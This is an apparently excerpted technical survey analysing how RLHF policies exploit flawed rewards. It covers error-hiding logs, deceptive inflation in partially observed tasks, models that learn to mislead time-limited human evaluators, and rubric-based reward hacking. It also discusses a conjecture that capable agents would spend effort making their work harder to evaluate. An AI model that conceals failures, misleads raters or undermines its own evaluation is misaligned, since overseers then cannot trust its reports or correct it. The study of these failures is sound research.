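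The collapse with "python" also shows a limit of the $J$ threshold. That verifier accepted every correct answer, so $J$ was $1 - \text{FPR}$ and could not be negative. The exact best response does not collapse in this case, because correct answers always get the top score and their probability cannot fall as $\beta$ shrinks. If the starting policy is correct 20% of the time and gives wrong answers containing the trigger 10% of the time, the best response ends up correct two-thirds of the time. The collapse must therefore come from how the algorithm learns. The equations of Rad and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism: among equally rewarded kinds of response, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. A policy's parameters also affect many responses at once, so training it to write fake programs more often may make it calculate less often.

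Using the accurate verifier once every ten steps mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every other step. In most cases the trigger words remained, but the models learned to combine them with correct reasoning.

### From verifiers to human raters

These results apply only partly to RLHF. Rad and colleagues flipped the verdict on each new response independently, whereas an RLHF policy gets its scores from a reward model that has already averaged over many ratings. The error left in those scores depends only on the prompt and the response, like the errors that Egashira and colleagues planted. But their triggers were much cruder than a human bias, because a single word was enough to earn the maximum score, whereas raters usually favour a feature without accepting every response that has it.

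The threshold at $J = 0$ is still useful if applied to each kind of prompt separately. If winning a comparison counts as acceptance, the accurate answer in the business-plan example is accepted 38% of the time and the flattering one 62%, so $J$ is −0.24. If such prompts are 10% of the total and raters favour the better answer by 73% to 27% on the rest, the average $J$ is 0.39. A developer who checked only the average would expect training to succeed on both kinds of prompt.

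The contrast between the two trigger words probably applies to flattery as well. If raters reward a compliment placed before sound criticism, the policy can learn to add compliments with little loss of accuracy, as with "Certainly". If they reward praise that replaces criticism, they reinforce the error itself, as with "python". A developer could not tell which of the two the raters are rewarding from their overall rate of agreement with experts.

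## Raters who cannot see everything the policy did

The raters in the business-plan example could read both answers in full. Someone who rates an AI agent that installs software or edits a large program usually sees much less, perhaps a log or a final summary, so they have to rate what they believe happened. A policy can then raise its score either by doing better work or by changing what the rater believes about the work.

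### A policy that always shows a clean log

Suppose an honest policy completes a task 60% of the time, and its log shows an error whenever it fails. A concealing policy succeeds only 50% of the time, perhaps because it skips checks that would produce error messages, and its log is always clean. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the true expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. The rater's scores depend on how the rater interprets a clean log.

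| Rater | Score for a clean log | Honest policy's average | Concealing policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes clean logs at face value | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Knows which policy wrote each log | 1.0 if honest, 0.5 if concealing | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expects concealment, cannot tell the policies apart | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The naive rater, who takes clean logs at face value, gives the concealing policy a perfect score, so training favours it. An informed rater, who knows which policy wrote each log and how often that policy succeeds, gives the concealing policy a score of 0.5, so concealment no longer gives the policy an advantage.

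Correct beliefs do not prevent concealment, however, if the rater cannot tell the two policies apart. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, the rater's belief must match what the policy does. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because the rater would correctly score an honest policy's clean logs at 1, and the policy could then raise its average score from 0.6 to 1.0 by concealing. Concealment is an equilibrium. The rater correctly scores clean logs at 0.5, and switching to honesty would lower the policy's average to 0.3, because its clean logs would still get 0.5 and its visible failures would get 0. The developer ends up with the worse policy even though the rater's beliefs are correct, and economists call this kind of outcome signal jamming.

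The informed rater deters concealment by changing the score of a clean log when the policy changes. Ordinary RLHF mostly lacks this feature, because the reward model gives identical logs the same score whichever policy produced them, and the policy keeps changing after the raters have finished. A rater who sees only one log also can't work out a success rate. But an honest policy produces ten clean logs in a row with probability $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, so a rater who saw ten from the same version of the policy would have good reason to suspect concealment.

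Changing the scores of individual logs doesn't solve the problem. If a clean log scores $v$ and a visible failure scores $f$, the honest policy averages $0.6v + 0.4f$ and the concealing policy averages $v$. The honest policy scores higher only if $f$ is greater than $v$, but then a policy that failed on purpose and left the failure visible would score higher than both.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

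Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem in general. Let $s$ be everything that happened during a run, $r(s)$ its total true reward and $O(s)$ the part the rater observes. On seeing $O(s)$, the rater assigns a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ to each run $s'$ that might have taken place. The rater then compares runs by their expected reward under this belief, with the usual Bradley-Terry random errors. With unlimited comparisons, a developer who assumes that the rater saw everything learns the reward

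$$\hat r(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, r(s').$$

The bias $b(s) = \hat r(s) - r(s)$ is the difference between what the rater believes a run was worth and what it was worth. Lang and colleagues call the positive part of this difference, $\max(0, b)$, the *overestimation error*, and $\max(0, -b)$ the *underestimation error*. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average score. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average true reward. An overjustifying policy gives up true reward so that the rater underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week and leaves no time to plan the next.

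Their main theorem says that if the best-scoring policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the best score, then the best-scoring one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that each run always produces the same observation. The reason is short. Averaged over a policy's runs,

$$\text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

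Moving from the truly best policy to the best-scoring one raises the average score and lowers the average true reward, so the right-hand side increases. Overestimation must therefore rise or underestimation must fall. With the naive rater, for example, the concealing policy raises average overestimation from 0 to 0.5. The theorem classifies the ways the policy can go wrong but does not quantify how much true reward it loses. The definitions also do not refer to intention, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without any plan to deceive.

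Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs a graphics driver and then, optionally, CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure incurs a further penalty, set to 1 here. A successful installation always leaves a message. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. The rater's *suspicion* is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

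| Chance that CUDA installs | Behaviour | True reward | Score at 50% suspicion | Score at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try, and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try, and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

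Hiding errors scores better than logging them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6. Even a rater who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure is too trusting, because the innocent explanation earns a much higher score than an admitted failure. Above 5/6, the agent logs its errors. This is the best behaviour when CUDA installs successfully half the time. When it installs only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious rater would take the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore makes a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is called overjustification and lowers true reward by 3.5. At that success rate, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right behaviour.

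In this example, a rater's suspicion can work against hidden failures because success produces a message. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then the add-on NumPy, which prints nothing if it installs successfully. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the rater dislikes reading it. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the detailed log, the best behaviour is to install NumPy quietly. If the rater believes there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for it anyway. Below 30%, it produces the detailed log. It never installs NumPy quietly, because a real attempt sometimes produces a visible error, and skipping NumPy always leaves the log silent. The concealing policy in the first example benefits from its clean logs in the same way.

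Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by fitting a reward to a simulated rater's choices and calculating the best policy for it. The agent's behaviour changed at the predicted level of suspicion in the CUDA example, and the NumPy results matched the theory in all but four cases. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show how real raters behave.

### When the developer knows what the rater believes

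The errors described so far come partly from treating the rater's judgement of a log as a judgement of the whole run. If the developer knew the belief $B$, they could use it to look for a reward function that explains the ratings. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true reward function, but sometimes leaves several that fit equally well, even with unlimited ratings.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely. Adding 10 to the value of success with messages off and subtracting 10 from the value of success with messages on changes neither the expected value of that log nor any rating. But if the installation has a 50% chance of success, hiding errors has an expected value of 8 under the altered reward and logging them has an expected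 value of −1.5, so a policy trained on that reward would hide errors.

In general, the ratings cannot reveal any change to the rewards that leaves the expected value of every log the same. Let $\mathbf B$ be the matrix of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each possible log, and let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that adds up the rewards of the individual steps in each run. Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings determine the total reward of every run up to a constant and an element of

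$$\ker \mathbf B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

The first set contains the changes that average to zero under the rater's belief, and the second contains those that some assignment of rewards to steps could produce. They call this overlap the *ambiguity*. If it contains anything besides zero, two different true rewards can produce the same ratings, as in the two-world argument, and more ratings will not remove the resulting error floor. In the NumPy example, the overlap contains only zero because runs share steps, so the ratings of visible runs determine the values of the hidden ones.

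The proposed repair builds $\mathbf B$ into the reward model's loss. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour. The repaired method chose the right one in three, including both NumPy cases, though they attribute one of the three to luck because the ambiguity allowed a worse answer. In the fourth, a CUDA installation with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, the policy still hid its errors.

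If there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes a correspondingly small mistake in the learned reward, though the multiplier depends on $\mathbf B$ and can be large. Long tasks add a further difficulty, according to *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), because the error in the learned reward depends on belief errors accumulated over the whole run.

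Measuring $\mathbf B$ would be hard, since it differs between people and nobody forms a belief about every file and process on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them. Another option is to combine cheap ratings of logs with a smaller number from people who inspect everything. The extra ratings could remove the ambiguity itself, because these people can distinguish runs that look identical in the log.

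### Do people rate misleading answers more highly?

The best-known experiment with human evaluators is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The evaluators had access to the relevant material but not enough time to check it thoroughly. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The models were of the 2023 generation and had about 7 billion parameters.

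Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once against a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and once against a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests themselves. They recruited 35 people through a freelancing site, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

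| Task and training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. Carelessness does not seem to explain the change, since evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Those programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues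 trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and argued that much of the effect came from flaws in the training setup. The question-answering model had received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used as a judge, rated 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models had not received the story at all, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct.

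Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the story again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other question-answering condition, the programming experiment or the study with human evaluators. In the programming experiment, training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

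Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either. That is true of some rating work, but the original paper had presented the setup as standard RLHF practice. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it trains on rewards given without any way to check its claims. They are weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect, particularly if the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. A policy that cannot see the story has little to gain from accuracy, so it can raise its score mainly by being persuasive.

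### Rating after the outcome

One response to hidden information is to delay the rating until the results are visible. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied advice whose value depends on what the user does next. In one example, a shopper needs an 8K television, but none of the three on offer is 8K. If the assistant admits this, the shopper buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If the assistant claims that one of them is 8K, the shopper buys it, may give a high rating on the spot, and gets a utility of −1.

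Liang and colleagues call a rating based on the user's own prediction a *foresight* value, and one based on an outcome drawn from a model of the world a *hindsight* value. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the user's decision and its result and shows them to the evaluator before asking for a rating. They show theoretically that hindsight generally reduces misalignment and improves the user's utility, even if the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. For this to hold, the simulator can be inaccurate, but it must not take the assistant's claims as evidence, because the assistant could then make it less accurate by lying.

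A short calculation shows why this matters. Let $U(a)$ be the true expected utility of a user's action $a$, and suppose the simulator's estimate $W(a)$ is never off by more than $\epsilon$. If evaluators score the simulated outcomes correctly, a policy $h$ that maximises the hindsight score satisfies

$$U(h) \ge W(h) - \epsilon \ge W(h^*) - \epsilon \ge U(h^*) - 2\epsilon,$$

where $h^*$ is the truly best policy, and $U$ and $W$ of a policy are averages over the actions it leads users to take. The loss is at most $2\epsilon$, however persuasive the assistant becomes. A foresight rating has no such limit, since the assistant's words can enlarge the user's error. The calculation is slightly optimistic about RLHS, because the evaluators also consider the conversation itself, and a pleasant lie may still influence them.

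Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model played the user, the evaluator and the simulator. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, which fell below zero in the shopping task. Training on hindsight ratings raised both.

They then tested two of the shopping assistants on 200 people in ten scenarios. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

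| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those could not have told the two assistants apart. An AI evaluator supplied all the training ratings, so the experiment is better evidence about how people respond to the finished assistants than about training on human ratings, even though Liang and colleagues checked in a separate study how well AI feedback agrees with human feedback.

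Shopping also suits the method because the buyer learns the important fact on opening the box. The flaw in a business plan may take years to show. A developer can simulate those years, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss what matters in long, multi-stage processes. Suppose the simulation reveals the flaw in a share $h$ of cases. Raters who see the plan fail choose the accurate answer 73% of the time, as careful raters would, and the others choose it 38% of the time. The accurate answer then wins a majority only if $h$ is above about 35%, so raters will still prefer flattery if the simulation stops too early to reveal the flaw that often.

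Some consequences never become visible. An unexploited security hole looks the same as secure code, and a shopper whom the assistant wrongly talks out of a good purchase may never learn of the mistake. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating. Hindsight feedback of this kind can expose false praise more easily than false criticism.

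### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Even a rater who sees every step may have to guess how the agent will behave later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who watches a clip of the car driving safely along the cliff has seen everything that happened, but their preference should depend on how well the car will drive after training.

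Standard models of preferences leave this out. Some assume that people add up the rewards in the clip, and others that people judge each action as if the agent would act perfectly afterwards. In the belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues, the rater imagines a policy $\pi_B$ and prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$\sigma\Big(c\Big[\sum_{\text{clip 1}} A^{\pi_B} - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} A^{\pi_B}\Big]\Big),$$

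leaving out the discount on later steps. The *advantage* $A^{\pi_B}$ of an action is how much better it is to take that action and then follow $\pi_B$ than to follow $\pi_B$ from the start. If the rater imagines a perfect agent, this becomes the older model.

Suppose a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a later choice worth 1 if the agent gets it right and −1 if it gets it wrong. The risky action is worth 0.4 on average for an agent that errs 30% of the time, and −0.2 for one that errs 60% of the time. A rater who expects 30% when the truth is 60% will favour the risky action, and the trained agent will lose 0.2 on average by taking it. A rater who expects 60% when the truth is 30% will favour the safe action, and the trained agent will miss out on 0.4.

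In this theory, a rater's belief is ideal if the resulting ratings lead to the best policy that training can achieve. Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound on the return lost when a rater's belief differs from this ideal by $\delta$ for one action in one situation, and discuss how to extend it to several such errors. A choice between two actions shows why the loss is limited. If the rater misjudges one action by $\delta$ and judges the other correctly, the rater can reverse their order only if the true gap is smaller than $\delta$. A policy that follows the rater's preference therefore loses less than $\delta$ each time it makes that choice. In the example, the rater overvalues the risky action by 0.6 and the loss is 0.2.

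If the rater gives unlimited, error-free ratings and the policy can learn any behaviour, the rater's ideal belief is that the agent is perfect. Neither condition holds in practice. In simulations that varied the rater's belief, policies usually did best when that belief was close to the ideal one, and assuming perfection often led to worse results. Dandekar and colleagues use the ideal belief as a theoretical reference point and do not propose calculating it. That belief is about the agent that training will produce, which does not exist yet when the rater votes.

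Their human study found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and that simple priming could change those beliefs. Two rating teams with the same values could therefore rate the same clips differently if their instructions gave them different impressions of the agent. A developer who pooled the ratings would see only the disagreement and might treat it as random error. If every team had the same mistaken impression, the ratings would agree and the developer would have even less reason to suspect a problem.

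## Qualities that no one rates

A policy can go wrong even when raters answer every question correctly, because the developer may not have asked about something that matters. For example, a developer who collects ratings of medical answers for accuracy and completeness doesn't learn whether the answers are too long for a patient to read. Correcting mistaken ratings would not supply that information. The harm depends on how much the policy neglects unrated qualities as it improves on the rated ones.

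### Agents with several tasks

Economists have asked the same question about employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who divides effort among several tasks and a principal who pays according to measured results. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

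Suppose the principal can measure only the first of two tasks and pays $\alpha$ per unit of measured result. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal, and let $C_{12}$ and $C_{22}$ be second derivatives of the agent's cost of effort. If the agent does not mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

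The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort on the unmeasured task falls when effort on the measured one rises by a unit. If both tasks are worth 1, the best rate of pay for the measured task is 1 when the tasks do not compete (a ratio of 0), 0.5 at a ratio of 0.5, and 0 at a ratio of 1. If work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the principal should pay more than the measured task is worth. Risk aversion and noisy measurement also reduce the rate.

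Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and does not mind how he divides them between speed and detail, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. Any bonus for finishing on time moves all the effort to speed. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, similarly showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective does not, in general, produce the best incentives, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. In a later survey, Prendergast (1999) predicted that complex jobs will typically not have explicit performance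 pay.

In RLHF, the closest equivalent to a flat fee is a weak reward or a heavy KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. This is the best response only if the starting policy, like the builder, already does a reasonable amount of the unrated work. If the starting policy never checks its facts, there is no fact-checking to preserve.

### The model of Wang and Huang

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task argument to AI systems. They conclude that any optimised agent will neglect the qualities its evaluation omits, whatever the training method. The result follows from four of their five axioms (the fifth concerns tools): output has at least two dimensions of quality, the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the output has, the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and effort is limited.

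Let $e_i$ be the effort the agent spends on quality $i$, out of a fixed total. The resulting quality is $g_i(e_i)$, which rises with effort but with diminishing returns. The principal values the output at $\sum w_i\, g_i(e_i)$. The agent behaves as if it maximised the same sum with different weights:

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if quality } i \text{ is rated,}\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

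Here $r_i > 0$ is the weight of quality $i$ in the reward. The parameter $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the $\lambda = 1/\beta$ of the covariance rule, is the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the evaluation. The remaining share follows the principal's own values, which the agent has somehow absorbed. At the agent's optimum, moving a little effort from one quality to another gains nothing, so

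$$\tilde w_i\, g_i'(e_i) = \mu$$

for every quality that gets any effort, with the same $\mu$ throughout. This is an equilibrium only in the sense that the agent has no better reply to a fixed evaluation.

The proof uses the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$, which is $1-\lambda$ for every unrated quality and larger for every rated one. If some unrated quality got more effort than is best for the principal, its marginal return $g_i'$ would be lower than at the principal's optimum, so $\mu$ would have to be less than $1-\lambda$ times its value there. Then every other quality, whose ratio is at least as high, would also get more effort, and the total would exceed the budget. The unrated quality must therefore get no more than is best, and strictly less if every quality gets some effort and at least one is rated. Since the principal's optimum is unique, total value falls.

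For example, suppose the principal values two qualities equally, each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has one unit of effort. The reward covers only the first quality, with weight 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$, so the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent spends effort in proportion to the square of the effective weight, which gives a split of 0.8 to 0.2, while the best split is 0.5 each. The unrated quality falls by 37%, from 0.707 to 0.447, but total value falls by only 5%, from 1.414 to 1.342.

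The total hardly moves because effort near the best split is worth about the same wherever the agent spends it, and the extra work on the rated quality makes up for much of what the other loses. Under the square-root assumption the ratio of actual to best value has a simple form,

$$\frac{W^*}{W^{\text{best}}} = \frac{\sum w_i \tilde w_i}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum \tilde w_i^2}},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the principal's weights and the agent's. Small angles cost little. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the loss in the example is 23%, and it never exceeds 29%.

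The loss is larger if one quality cannot make up for another. Suppose the value is the product of the two qualities, much as the builder's work is worthless without attention to detail. An agent that puts weight $\lambda$ on the rated quality and $1-\lambda$ on the product loses 13% of the value at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 78% at $\lambda = 0.9$. Wang and Huang prove that some loss is inevitable, but its size depends on how the qualities combine, which the axioms do not specify.

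### What the axioms leave out

No alignment researcher should want to deny Wang and Huang's axioms. But their result also depends on the formula for $\tilde w_i$, a separate behavioural assumption, and on $\lambda$ being above zero. If $\lambda$ is zero, the agent serves the principal perfectly however little the evaluation covers. Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, so its value must be measured for each system. The third axiom, that effort responds to evaluation, makes a positive $\lambda$ plausible, but it does not imply that the rest of the behaviour follows the principal's values in exactly the right proportions.

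Because total effort is fixed and the agent already wants the right things, a reward that covers only some qualities can only reduce total value, so the weakest possible reward is best. If the reward weight in the two-quality example falls from 1 to 0.1, effort splits 0.55 to 0.45 and total value recovers to 1.413. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal faces a trade-off, since pay can also make the agent work harder. The developer in RLHF faces one too, because the starting policy usually falls short on the rated qualities and training improves them. Wang and Huang's model has no starting policy, so it cannot show whether a given round of training helped.

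The argument also assumes that every quality draws on one pool of effort, which for a language model might be the number of tokens or the amount of computation it can use. This assumption fits the choice between checking sources and polishing the layout of a report with a length limit, but it fits politeness and accuracy less well, because a polite answer need not use up anything that accuracy requires. Wang and Huang acknowledge that reasoning effort may improve several qualities at once, which would weaken the distortion but remove it only if the overlap is complete.

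The second axiom is also broader than the proof, which covers only evaluations that give some qualities no weight. The axiom lets the evaluation compress $N$ qualities into $K$ numbers in any way. For example, a single score equal to $\sum w_i q_i$, the principal's own valuation, satisfies it with $K = 1$, yet an agent that maximised this score would do exactly what the principal wants.

### What the distortion index predicts

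Wang and Huang call the ratio $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$ the *distortion index*. A developer could in principle calculate it before deployment, taking $r_i$ from the reward model's gradients and $w_i$ from surveys or experts. Wang and Huang claim that if all qualities respond to effort the same way, a rated quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort and one with an index below 1 gets too little.

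Three equally valued qualities with square-root returns are enough for a counterexample. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the rater weights the first two qualities at 1.2 and 5 but does not rate the third.

| Quality | Index | Effort | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, rated with weight 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Second, rated with weight 5 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Third, unrated | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

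The first quality has an index above 1 but gets about a third of the effort it should, because the second is rewarded so heavily that it takes effort from everything else. Dividing the agent's optimality condition by the principal's shows that a quality gets too much effort when its index exceeds $\mu^*/\mu^{\text{best}}$, the ratio of the two values of $\mu$. In this example the ratio is 1.87. With indices of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.66, and the first quality gets 62% of the effort despite an index below 1. Even the two-quality example contradicts the claim, since the rated quality there has an index of exactly 1 and gets 0.8 instead of 0.5.

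A second claim, that the quality with the higher index gets more effort, holds only if the principal values the qualities equally. If the second of two qualities is worth four times as much as the first and has half the index, it still gets four times the effort. At least with square-root returns, the index ranks qualities by the effort each gets as a multiple of the best amount, so it is useful for finding the most neglected qualities among those that the developer rates.

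The index cannot rank the qualities that nobody rates, because they all have the same value, $1-\lambda$. If brevity and safety are both unrated, for example, a developer cannot use it to predict which one training will sacrifice first. The calculation also requires a list of the unrated qualities and their importance, and a developer who has such a list could begin rating some of them.

Wang and Huang present the index as a single explanation for sycophancy, padding and other exploits. They attribute sycophancy to a reward that gives user satisfaction too much weight, which is a bias on a rated quality, as in the business-plan example. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats neglect of unmeasured qualities as one of several mechanisms of reward hacking and advises against combining these mechanisms into one rate.

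### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when a policy uses tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Each tool adds at least one quality (whether the agent uses it correctly), and under their fifth axiom, each pair in a fixed share of the pairs of tools adds another (whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other). If every pair counts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. Rating each quality uses at least a fixed amount of the budget, so if the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

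That deduction is valid, but a fixed share of interacting pairs is a strong assumption. Wang and Huang defend it by pointing out that tools which never interact would offer no advantage when combined. But in an intermediate case, where each tool interacts with at most five others, there are at most 3.5 qualities per tool, and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools could cover them all.

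They anticipate the objection that one reward model could judge the whole task, and reply that a single score counts as only one dimension of evaluation, so coverage would be $1/N$. This reply has the difficulty noted earlier with the second axiom. The agent optimises a weighted sum, which is a single number, and what matters is whether the weights are right. If the score depends on whether the finished program works, it responds to faults in many tool pairs at once, without anyone having to list them.

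It also doesn't follow that loss grows as coverage falls. Wang and Huang cite their first result to support this claim, but that result compares an incomplete evaluation with the ideal, not with another incomplete evaluation. The table extends the square-root example to equally valued qualities, with $\lambda = 0.5$, all pairs of tools interacting, and one rated quality per tool. In the first loss column, each rated quality has a reward weight of 1. In the second, the developer keeps the total reward weight equal to the number of qualities, so the weight on each rated quality rises as coverage falls.

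| Tools | Qualities | Share rated | Value lost, weight of 1 each | Value lost, fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 15 | 33% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 10 | 55 | 18% | 4.9% | 31% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2% | 0.9% | 73% |

With constant weights, the loss peaks when a third of the qualities are rated and shrinks towards zero as that share falls. A few rated qualities can't draw much effort away from thousands of others, which the agent continues to serve because the model assumes that it half shares the principal's values. With the total weight fixed, the loss approaches the whole of the best achievable value. That value grows with the number of qualities, so the absolute loss grows without limit, but this loss comes from a reward concentrated on fewer and fewer things. The same example undermines the claim that wider coverage and a smaller $\lambda$ always reinforce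 each other, since rating more qualities increases the loss when coverage is low and weights are constant. Wang and Huang offer an intuition for the claim but no proof.

Wang and Huang describe a practical way to test the claim about tools, which is to give the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that its evaluation omits. They report no results.

### The conjectured capability threshold

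So far, the theory has assumed that the agent takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent above some threshold of capability would also spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, because further effort on the work itself brings diminishing returns while the gain from weaker evaluation grows. They also conjecture that the principal's total value may fall just above this threshold, making a more capable agent worth less.

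The argument assumes that evaluation coverage never improves as the agent becomes more capable. It also assumes that the net benefit of interfering rises steadily with capability, which Wang and Huang say they have not verified in general. The experiment by Wen and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea of a high threshold, since training made even their small models write programs that were harder for people to check.

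### Evidence from rubrics

The clearest evidence that training neglects unrated qualities comes from *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one to produce a reward. A rubric shows what the developer asked for. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. They separated two ways the reward could fail. The checker could credit criteria that the answer had not met, or the rubric could omit something.

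A weak checker failed in the first way. By the end of training on medical questions, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that the checker had newly credited, up from 39% at the first measurement. For a stronger checker, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training, that rate stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. Judges who used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger checker to the untrained model, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and their overall quality had declined. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence linking these changes to the rubric's design as correlational.

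*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger gap in simulated medical consultations. Training raised coverage of the listed points by 5 percentage points, but appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The experimenters assessed appropriateness using physicians' criteria held out from training. The same judge scored both measures, so the difference came from the criteria, not the judge. Two judges from different model families, shown the answers without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one of them in nearly all pairs.

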